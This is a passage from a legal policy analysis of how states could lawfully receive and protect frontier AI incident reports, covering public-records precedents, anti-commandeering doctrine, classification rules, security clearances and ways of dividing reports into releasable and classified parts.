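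The county released the data later that year, according to the Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009). The California Planning & Development Report quoted the county's deputy counsel, Robert Nakamae, complaining that the ruling created "a gaping loophole in federal laws." But if the county had won, any local government could have hidden an embarrassing record by sending it to the federal government and asking for protection.

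The loophole could still matter for AI reports. Suppose California received an incident report under SB 53 and sent a copy to the Under Secretary, who shared it with Ohio. A federal bar worded like section 673 would protect Ohio's copy but leave California's original subject to California law. The 2015 Act avoids this by covering information shared "by or with" a state. Congress could use the same phrase for AI but limit it to reports that developers write, so that states could not use it to hide their own records.

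The second dispute began after several trains carrying crude oil from North Dakota's Bakken field exploded. In May 2014 the US Department of Transportation ordered railroads to tell state emergency commissions the routes of trains carrying more than a million gallons of this oil and the number expected each week in each county. Railroads asked the states to sign agreements to keep this information confidential.

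Some states signed confidentiality agreements, but others, including Washington and Montana, refused because their laws favored disclosure. In June federal officials told the railroads that the notices were not security-sensitive information under federal law. Washington, California and several other states then released notices showing which counties the trains passed through and how often. The order required railroads to notify the states but did not bar the states from disclosing the notices, so each state followed its own law.

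In Maryland, the Department of the Environment decided to give the notices to journalists. Norfolk Southern and CSX, the railroads involved, sued in July 2014 to block the release. In August 2015 a Baltimore judge ruled that the state could release the notices, because he was not persuaded that disclosure would harm the companies' business or security. Frontier developers would have a stronger case for keeping their security measures secret, since anyone can see a train pass through a town. But they too could face a separate lawsuit in each state.

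Congress later ordered the department to protect confidential information in such notices. Under a 2019 rule, railroads can mark the parts they consider secret, though the mark does not guarantee that a state will withhold them.

The third dispute, *ACLU of New Jersey v. County of Hudson* (2002), shows the effect a federal bar on disclosure can have. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal immigration service held hundreds of people in New Jersey county jails under contracts with the counties. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for their names, relying partly on a state law that made lists of inmates public. In March 2002 a state judge ordered the counties to release the names.

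Three weeks later the immigration service issued an emergency rule that barred state and local jails from releasing information about its detainees. A New Jersey appeals court held in June that the rule overrode the state's disclosure laws, even though the ACLU had made its request and won its case before the rule existed.

A clause in the statute would protect AI reports much more safely than a rule from the Under Secretary like the immigration service's. The immigration service already had broad power over the people it detained, while the Under Secretary's power over the opt-in is mainly procedural. A state could argue that this power does not extend to overriding a public-records law. As the Santa Clara opinion noted, the US Supreme Court has held that a federal agency cannot override state law unless Congress gives it the authority.

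### Can Congress make a state keep a secret?

Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress cannot order states to pass laws or run federal programs. A state might argue that a federal ban on releasing the reports breaks this rule by telling state officials how to answer records requests under state law.

*Reno v. Condon* (2000) is the most helpful precedent for Congress. South Carolina challenged a federal law that limits when state motor vehicle departments can release drivers' personal information. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that it regulated states as owners of databases and did not require their legislatures to pass laws or their officials to help regulate private citizens.

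States have a better argument under *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. The court held that Congress cannot forbid a legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one. It also held that federal law overrides state law only when the federal law regulates private actors. The court said the drivers' privacy law was different because it applied to an activity that both states and private companies engage in.

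Only governments answer public-records requests, so a clause that only overrode state records laws could look like an order aimed at the states alone. Congress could reply that the clause gives developers a federal right to confidentiality, and that it restricts federal information whoever holds it. The second point would be more convincing if the clause also bound assessors, consultants and other private recipients. No court appears to have struck down the existing bars on this ground, but few cases have tested them.

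A voluntary opt-in with conditions is easier to defend, because a state that objects can decline the reports and leave its records law unchanged. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an order that would have made states take ownership of radioactive waste but upheld financial incentives to manage it. Hudson County's case also involved a voluntary arrangement, since the county had agreed to hold federal detainees.

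A state would probably fail if it objected that section 9 of the FRONTIER Act leaves it little choice because it could not demand the same information itself. The 1992 ruling also lets Congress offer states a choice between regulating by federal standards and having federal law displace their own. A state that declined the reports would not lose any federal money.

The opt-in raises the question of who can consent for a state. An attorney general usually has no power to set aside a public-records law that the legislature passed. The federal statute should therefore make its bar apply as soon as the attorney general opts in, so that the protection does not depend on a promise from the state. Congress could also require the legislature's approval, which would make the state's consent clearer. But Texas and some other states hold regular sessions only every second year, so their attorneys general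 could wait a long time for a first report.

### Legislatures, contractors and lawsuits

State legislators may want to read a report, for example to find out why the attorney general did nothing about it. A bar on public-records requests does not clearly cover a legislative subpoena. Section 673 is stricter because it stops a state from giving the information to "any party" without the submitter's consent. It lets federal officials inform Congress but has no exception for state legislatures, so a developer might be able to keep a report of its own accident from a state committee.

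Congress could allow a small state legislative committee to read reports in a closed session. A member could still disclose a report by reading it aloud, and would probably face no penalty in state court because most state constitutions protect what legislators say in debate. The federal government might be able to prosecute the member if Congress had made disclosure a crime. In *United States v. Gillock* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to let a Tennessee state senator keep evidence of his legislative acts out of a federal bribery trial.

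Attorneys general often hire private law firms for large cases and would probably hire outside experts to interpret the reports. A consultant who reads a developer's security plans on a state's behalf might work for a competitor the next year. The chemical law applies its secrecy rules to state contractors as well as employees, and a clause for AI reports should do the same. States could also require consultants to return their copies and to agree not to work for a competitor for a fixed period.

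Disclosure is harder to control in lawsuits because court filings are normally public. If an attorney general sued a developer for reporting a theft late, the complaint could give the dates when the developer learned of the theft and reported it, without explaining how the thief got in. If the state instead alleged that the developer had ignored its own security framework, it would probably have to describe the weakness. The state could ask the judge to seal those passages, but judges start by presuming that the public may read court filings.

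Congress could not simply copy CIRCIA's rules on lawsuits, which prevent courts and regulators from using a company's report as evidence. If the FRONTIER Act had the same rule, an attorney general could read a late report but could not show it to a judge to prove that it was late. The 2015 Act's limits on enforcement could cause similar problems. A better rule would let attorneys general use the reports in cases under the FRONTIER Act, with dangerous details under seal.

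People injured by a model might also subpoena the state's copy for their own lawsuits. The Supreme Court considered a similar dispute in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), after a woman died in a crash at an intersection in Washington state. Her husband wanted the county's accident records, but a federal law kept information gathered for a road-safety funding program out of court. The justices upheld that law but ruled that it did not cover records the sheriff had collected for ordinary police work. They did not decide whether Congress had interfered too much with state courts.

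CIRCIA similarly keeps a company's report out of court, along with documents created solely to prepare it, but not the underlying records. If Congress applied that rule to private lawsuits over AI accidents, an injured person could not use the developer's incident report but could still demand the server logs and emails that show what happened.

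## Could states receive classified or security-controlled parts?

Classification can keep a report from the state itself, whereas a federal bar on state disclosure keeps it from the public after the state has received it. If federal officials classified a passage about a stolen model, a state attorney general without a clearance could not read that passage, even with a legal right to the rest of the report.

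The state access clauses in the bill before the US House of Representatives do not mention classified information. The bill addresses it only for submissions to Congress. When the Secretary of Commerce notifies Congress of an emergency order, section 8 requires an unclassified submission "to the maximum extent practicable" but allows a classified annex.

### When officials can classify a developer's report

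Most classified information falls under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order lets an authorized official classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it belongs to one of several listed categories. These include weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in infrastructure that matter to national security, so a test showing that a model helps with a biological weapon would easily fall into a listed category.

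The order also covers only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the federal government. A developer's report does not clearly meet this condition. Commerce could argue that the developer wrote the report for the government, because a statute required it, and that the department controls the copy in its files. But the developer gathered the facts for its own purposes and still owns them. President Clinton's 1995 order defined control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information, which does not fit a document that a company wrote.

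President Carter's 1978 order was clearer. It barred officials from classifying the product of private research that drew on no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The present order does not repeat that language, but Congress has also treated private secrets as a separate problem. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, a power it would hardly need if it could classify the application.

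A company's filing probably does not become classified just because its contents are dangerous. Even if Commerce classified its own copy, the order gives it no obvious power to make the developer keep the original secret, so the developer could still give the original to a state.

### What federal officials add

Federal test results are different because the government produces them. The 2 June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created the voluntary testing framework, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

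Agencies may share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate," but the order does not name the states as recipients. It mentions state authorities only as possible users of cybersecurity tools, including the covered models. A state hospital system might therefore use a model whose federal test results the state's attorney general cannot see.

The government has also kept the rules of the process secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework, finished by early August, was still confidential. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, but states learned no more from this than the public did.

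Semafor's *View* defended some of the secrecy because the tests could give the government an early look at abilities useful for attacking and defending computer systems. This is a good reason to hide the test methods but a weaker reason to hide which companies took part. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on a lawsuit against federal agencies amid criticism of how little they had revealed about the testing.

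Suppose the NSA gives a developer a classified result and the developer copies it into a report to Commerce. The copied passage stays classified, but the developer's own test results on the same page are unclassified. The developer would also have to leave the passage out of a report to California, so a state could not obtain it by collecting its own reports. Similarly, if someone steals a model's weights, the developer's account of when it lost them is unclassified, but an intelligence agency's conclusion about which foreign government took them may be classified.

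### Nuclear-weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons regardless of who produced it, unless the government has declassified it. The Act calls this "Restricted Data." A bomb design that a private engineer worked out at home, without seeing any government documents, would be Restricted Data.

Nobody knows how far the courts would enforce that rule against private parties. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had assembled from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case that September, after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

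AI developers could produce Restricted Data when they test their models. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. If a model gave a correct and still secret nuclear design detail during a developer's own test, the transcript could contain Restricted Data even with no federal official involved. The developer could not then lawfully send the transcript to a state office whose staff weren't authorized to see it, even if state law required it.

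The invented training-run report would therefore divide roughly as follows.

| Field | Developer's own account | Additions that officials could classify |
|---|---|---|
| Computing total | Unclassified | Very little, unless the run was secret work for the government |
| Site and layout | Unclassified | A federal study of how someone could attack the cluster |
| Protection of the weights | Unclassified | Intelligence about who is trying to steal them |
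| Test results | Unclassified, apart from any nuclear-weapons data | Results of the NSA's or another agency's tests |

Officials could try to classify a collection of these reports. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and meets the order's other conditions. A federal map of the weakest point in every large U.S. cluster could well qualify, because the government would have produced it. A single developer's report would not qualify just because Commerce had stored it with fourteen others.

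### Who in a state may read classified material

*Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 White House executive order, requires federal employees seeking access to have a favorable background investigation, a demonstrated need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) sets the rules for state officials. A federal agency must sponsor them, and their access normally stops at the Secret level, though the sponsoring agency can allow Top Secret access case by case.

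Once governors sign a nondisclosure agreement, they may receive classified information without the usual background investigation, unless the official granting access finds disqualifying conduct. Because the rule uses the word "may," a governor cannot insist on seeing a report. Governors also cannot pass this privilege to anyone else.

State attorneys general, the officials chosen to receive reports under the FRONTIER Act, have no such exception in the 2010 order. There is no confirmation that a later amendment added one. As state personnel, they can apply for a clearance, but they need a sponsor. A governor who had read a classified report could not describe it to an uncleared attorney general. In 43 states, the attorney general is elected separately from the governor and may belong to the other party.

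The President could add attorneys general without Congress, through a short amendment to the executive order that created the governors' exception. The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information* requires background investigations for executive-branch employees "except as may be permitted by the President." The strongest objection is that attorneys general would want to read the reports partly to bring lawsuits, whereas governors mainly need secrets to prepare for emergencies.

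A state also needs an approved place to keep classified documents. For Secret documents, the Department of Homeland Security or another agency must inspect and approve the facility, and the head of the state office must sign a security agreement. A state can't keep Top Secret documents unless the federal government runs the location full time. Many states already have approved rooms in their fusion centers, where state and federal officials share information about terrorism and crime. An attorney general's office is less likely to have one. Any outside experts it hired to interpret a report would have to qualify under the separate rules for contractors.

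Nuclear information is even harder for states to obtain. The 2010 order covers only information classified under Executive Order 13526 or its predecessor or successor orders, and it does not change the powers of the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under the Atomic Energy Act. Neither the governors' exception nor an ordinary Secret clearance would by itself give a state official access to a transcript containing Restricted Data.

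Once a state official has a classified document, the state's public-records law cannot force its release, because the 2010 order overrides that law. The order also lets officials disclose classified information to people without clearances when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. For example, if a stolen model were about to disable a hospital's computers, a federal official could tell the state immediately. But the order does not give states a right to be told that they could enforce in court.

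### Clearances for election officials

After Russian hackers probed state election systems in 2016, the federal government tried to quickly grant security clearances to a group of state officials. It had warned officials in the affected states, but Nextgov's *Senate Intel Leaders Slam DHS Communication with State Election Officials* (2017) reported that the warnings sometimes failed to reach the people who ran elections, either because those people lacked clearances or because state offices had no clear lines of communication between them. A state's top election official, like its attorney general, often belongs to a different party from the governor and has a separate staff.

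In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security began offering security clearances to election officials, eventually up to three in each state. By March 2018 only about 20 of the possible 150 officials had them, according to Axios' *Nielsen* (2018). Maine Public found that federal officials had identified only one person in Maine for clearance, someone other than Secretary of State Matt Dunlap, who described the process as "still very, very slow."

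To get around the delay, the department granted interim Secret clearances and widely used "day read-ins," which let officials see classified material for a day, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Courthouse News reported that some election officials would get clearances in a single day. The department also worked with intelligence agencies to declassify information, because it could not always release another agency's secrets itself.

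Route Fifty (2018) reported that 100 state and local officials had full clearances by October 2018, a few weeks before the midterm elections. If all 100 belonged to the original group, a third of that group was still waiting. In December 2019 Congress made the effort a legal duty. The U.S. Code's *Information sharing with State election officials* directs federal officials to sponsor a clearance up to the top secret level for each state's eligible chief election official.

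At the 2018 pace of about 80 clearances in seven months, clearing three people in every attorney general's office would take about 13 months. New attorneys general cannot inherit their predecessors' clearances, so some of the work would have to be repeated after each election. This November, for example, Democrats gained the office in five states, and each of those new attorneys general would need a clearance.

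Christopher Krebs, then the department's top cybersecurity official, called the focus on clearances a "distraction," saying he could get urgent information to uncleared officials "one way or another." The interim clearances and read-ins suggest he was largely right about emergencies. But his department wanted the states to have the information. A federal AI office that preferred not to share its reports could cite state officials' lack of clearances as a reason to send nothing.

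### Controlled unclassified information

Most of a developer's report would probably be controlled unclassified information, which officials can share with people who have no clearance. A 2010 executive order, *Controlled Unclassified Information*, created this category to replace each agency's own markings. The category excludes classified information and atomic energy secrets. Detailed rules followed in 2016, in part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

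Under those rules, information qualifies only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control it. Trade secrets in federal files qualify, but the developer's own copy does not, because the rules exclude information that a company keeps in its own systems unless the company received it from the government or created it for the government.

An agency can share such information with a state for any "lawful government purpose," which the rules define broadly enough to include state law enforcement. An attorney general enforcing the FRONTIER Act should easily meet that test. The agency must still obey any stricter law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, and it can limit who receives a particular document.

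The agency should sign an agreement with the state whenever it can. The agreement must at least require the state to follow the federal handling rules and report any failure to do so, and it must warn that misuse can bring penalties under other laws. The agency can share information without an agreement if the need is urgent, but it must tell the state that the federal government strongly encourages it to protect the information. This exception would be useful in the first hours after an incident.

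The agreement does not by itself override a state public-records law. In New York, neither a federal marking nor an official's promise of secrecy would make a report exempt from disclosure. Part 2002 mostly governs how agencies handle information that other laws protect, so an Illinois court might look in those laws for a specific prohibition on release and find none.

Because of this gap, the less sensitive parts of a report could be the hardest for a state to withhold. Federal law would protect a classified page from a records request, but whether a state could withhold an unclassified description of how a model's weights are secured would depend on state law. A federal bar on state disclosure would close the gap and give officials less reason to classify a passage just to keep it from the public.

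### Notices of nuclear shipments

States already receive one kind of protected notice directly from companies. In 1980 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make sure governors hear about nuclear waste shipments before the waste crosses their states. Under commission rules in effect since 1982, a company moving spent reactor fuel must notify the governor, or an official the governor has chosen, several days in advance.

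The company splits its notice into a letter and a separate sheet. The letter describes the shipment and names the shipper, the carrier and the route. The sheet gives the dates and times, and the state must protect it until at least ten days after the shipment enters the state or starts there. The schedule is the information a saboteur needs most, and the letter is still useful without it.

The schedule is Safeguards Information, a category of unclassified information that the Atomic Energy Act protects. Access ordinarily requires a need to know and a background check, but the commission's rules waive the check for governors and their chosen representatives. Unauthorized disclosure can lead to civil and criminal penalties. This arrangement suits an emergency better than the 2010 order on classified information, because the governor can designate someone who will be on duty when the truck arrives.

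The commission has kept the system for more than forty years and extended the notices to Native American tribes in 2012. It probably would not have done so if governors' offices had often leaked schedules. It does not seem to have published a count of leaks or of cases in which a notice helped police, so the main evidence that the system works is that it has lasted. A shipping schedule is also easier to protect than an AI report, because it stops being useful to thieves once the truck has passed, while information about a weakness in a developer's security could stay useful to them for years.

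Congress could use the same form of notice for AI incidents. The first page would give the date, the type of incident and any immediate danger to the public. A separate sheet would describe how the intruder got in, and only a few named people in each state could read it.

### Ways to divide a report

Issuing an unclassified report with a classified annex would need little new law. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders already uses this format for Congress, and Executive Order 13526 directs officials to use a separate addendum when classified information is a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. States would get the main report without waiting for security clearances. This approach does not work when the classified information is the main finding, for instance when an NSA test finds an attack that works against the power grid.

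The bill separately provides for a "confidential annex" to IVO assessments, which the public version can leave out to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The annex is not classified merely because it is called confidential, and an attorney general with a right to the full assessment should receive it. Congress should say so, since an Under Secretary could easily treat "confidential" as a reason to withhold the annex.

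A summary written for release to states would work better when an important finding is secret. Intelligence agencies already write reports this way, with a version below a "tear line" that omits sources and methods. For the power grid, the summary could identify the kind of control system the model can disable and what operators should change, without describing the attack. However, the official who writes the summary may be slow or may remove too much.

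In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) proposed a similar division for the June framework, under which the government would publish the abilities that trigger a review but keep its tests secret. For decades, the government has published export-control thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. If the review triggers were public, a state could at least ask whether a model had met them.

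One cleared officer in each state could read the annex and judge whether the summary was fair. Fifty clearances are manageable, but an officer who finds something alarming can't describe it to an uncleared superior. *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info*, a Federation of American Scientists comment on the 2010 order, described this as a paradox, because "information sharing" also implies "information non-sharing" with everyone else. It suggested that some qualified people might choose to forgo access. An attorney general might be one of them, since a lawyer who reads a secret and later puts the same fact in a complaint may have to prove that it came from another source.

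A cleared attorney general would also have trouble using the annex in court. A federal law sets procedures for handling classified evidence in federal criminal trials, but it does not cover a state's civil suit against a developer. The federal government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out. The developer's unclassified account is therefore far more useful to a state for enforcement than the annex.

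Reading rooms solve the storage problem. A cleared state officer could read Secret material at the state's fusion center or a federal office, such as an FBI field office, and Top Secret material at a federally run site. For AI reports, the most practical arrangement is to give every state an unclassified report, with a release summary when federal officials have added secrets, and to have one cleared officer in each state who can visit a reading room when the summary is not enough. Clearing every attorney general's legal team would cost more and add little.

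### If officials classify too much

A right to unclassified reports gives states little if the agency that must share them can decide what to classify. An Under Secretary who wanted to keep a report from the states could add a paragraph of classified test results, mark the whole document Secret and tell the attorneys general that they lacked clearance. The order has good rules against this, but the people most likely to enforce them work for the same government that classified the report.

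Officials have long tended to classify too much. In 1971, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He thought people who classified documents worried mostly about embarrassing the government. Congress acknowledged the problem when it passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* discusses. The Act was meant partly to get more information to state and local governments, and it created a position in the Department of Homeland Security whose duties include teaching them how to challenge a classification.

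Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. They also may not classify it when there is significant doubt about the need to. Anyone who lawfully holds a classified document can challenge its status. A state attorney general without a clearance doesn't hold the document but, like any member of the public, can request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. The panel has often released at least part of what it reviewed, but it can take years, and by then the model in question would be obsolete.

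Congress could do more by requiring that reports be forwarded before any agency adds to them. If it set a 24-hour deadline, the deadline should apply to the developer's original report. The Under Secretary would then have no document combining developer and agency material to classify. If officials claimed that part of the original was itself secret, they would have to state which of the order's conditions it met, mark the passage and send the rest on time.

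For federal additions, the statute could set a deadline of perhaps seven days for a release summary and require an inspector general to compare a sample of summaries with the full reports. The office could also tell Congress each year how many reports it had withheld from states in whole or in part. A sudden rise could reflect either abuse or an unusually dangerous year, and congressional committees with cleared staff could read the withheld pages to find out which.

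Most of these checks would not apply to the June framework, because developers take part voluntarily and the results do not have to be included in a report to Commerce. If Congress wanted states to know what the NSA had found, it would have to require a release summary of each completed test, whether or not the developer later reported an incident. That requirement might discourage some developers from volunteering. They would have less reason to object if the summary were limited to the model's name, the date of the test and any precautions that hospitals or utilities should take.
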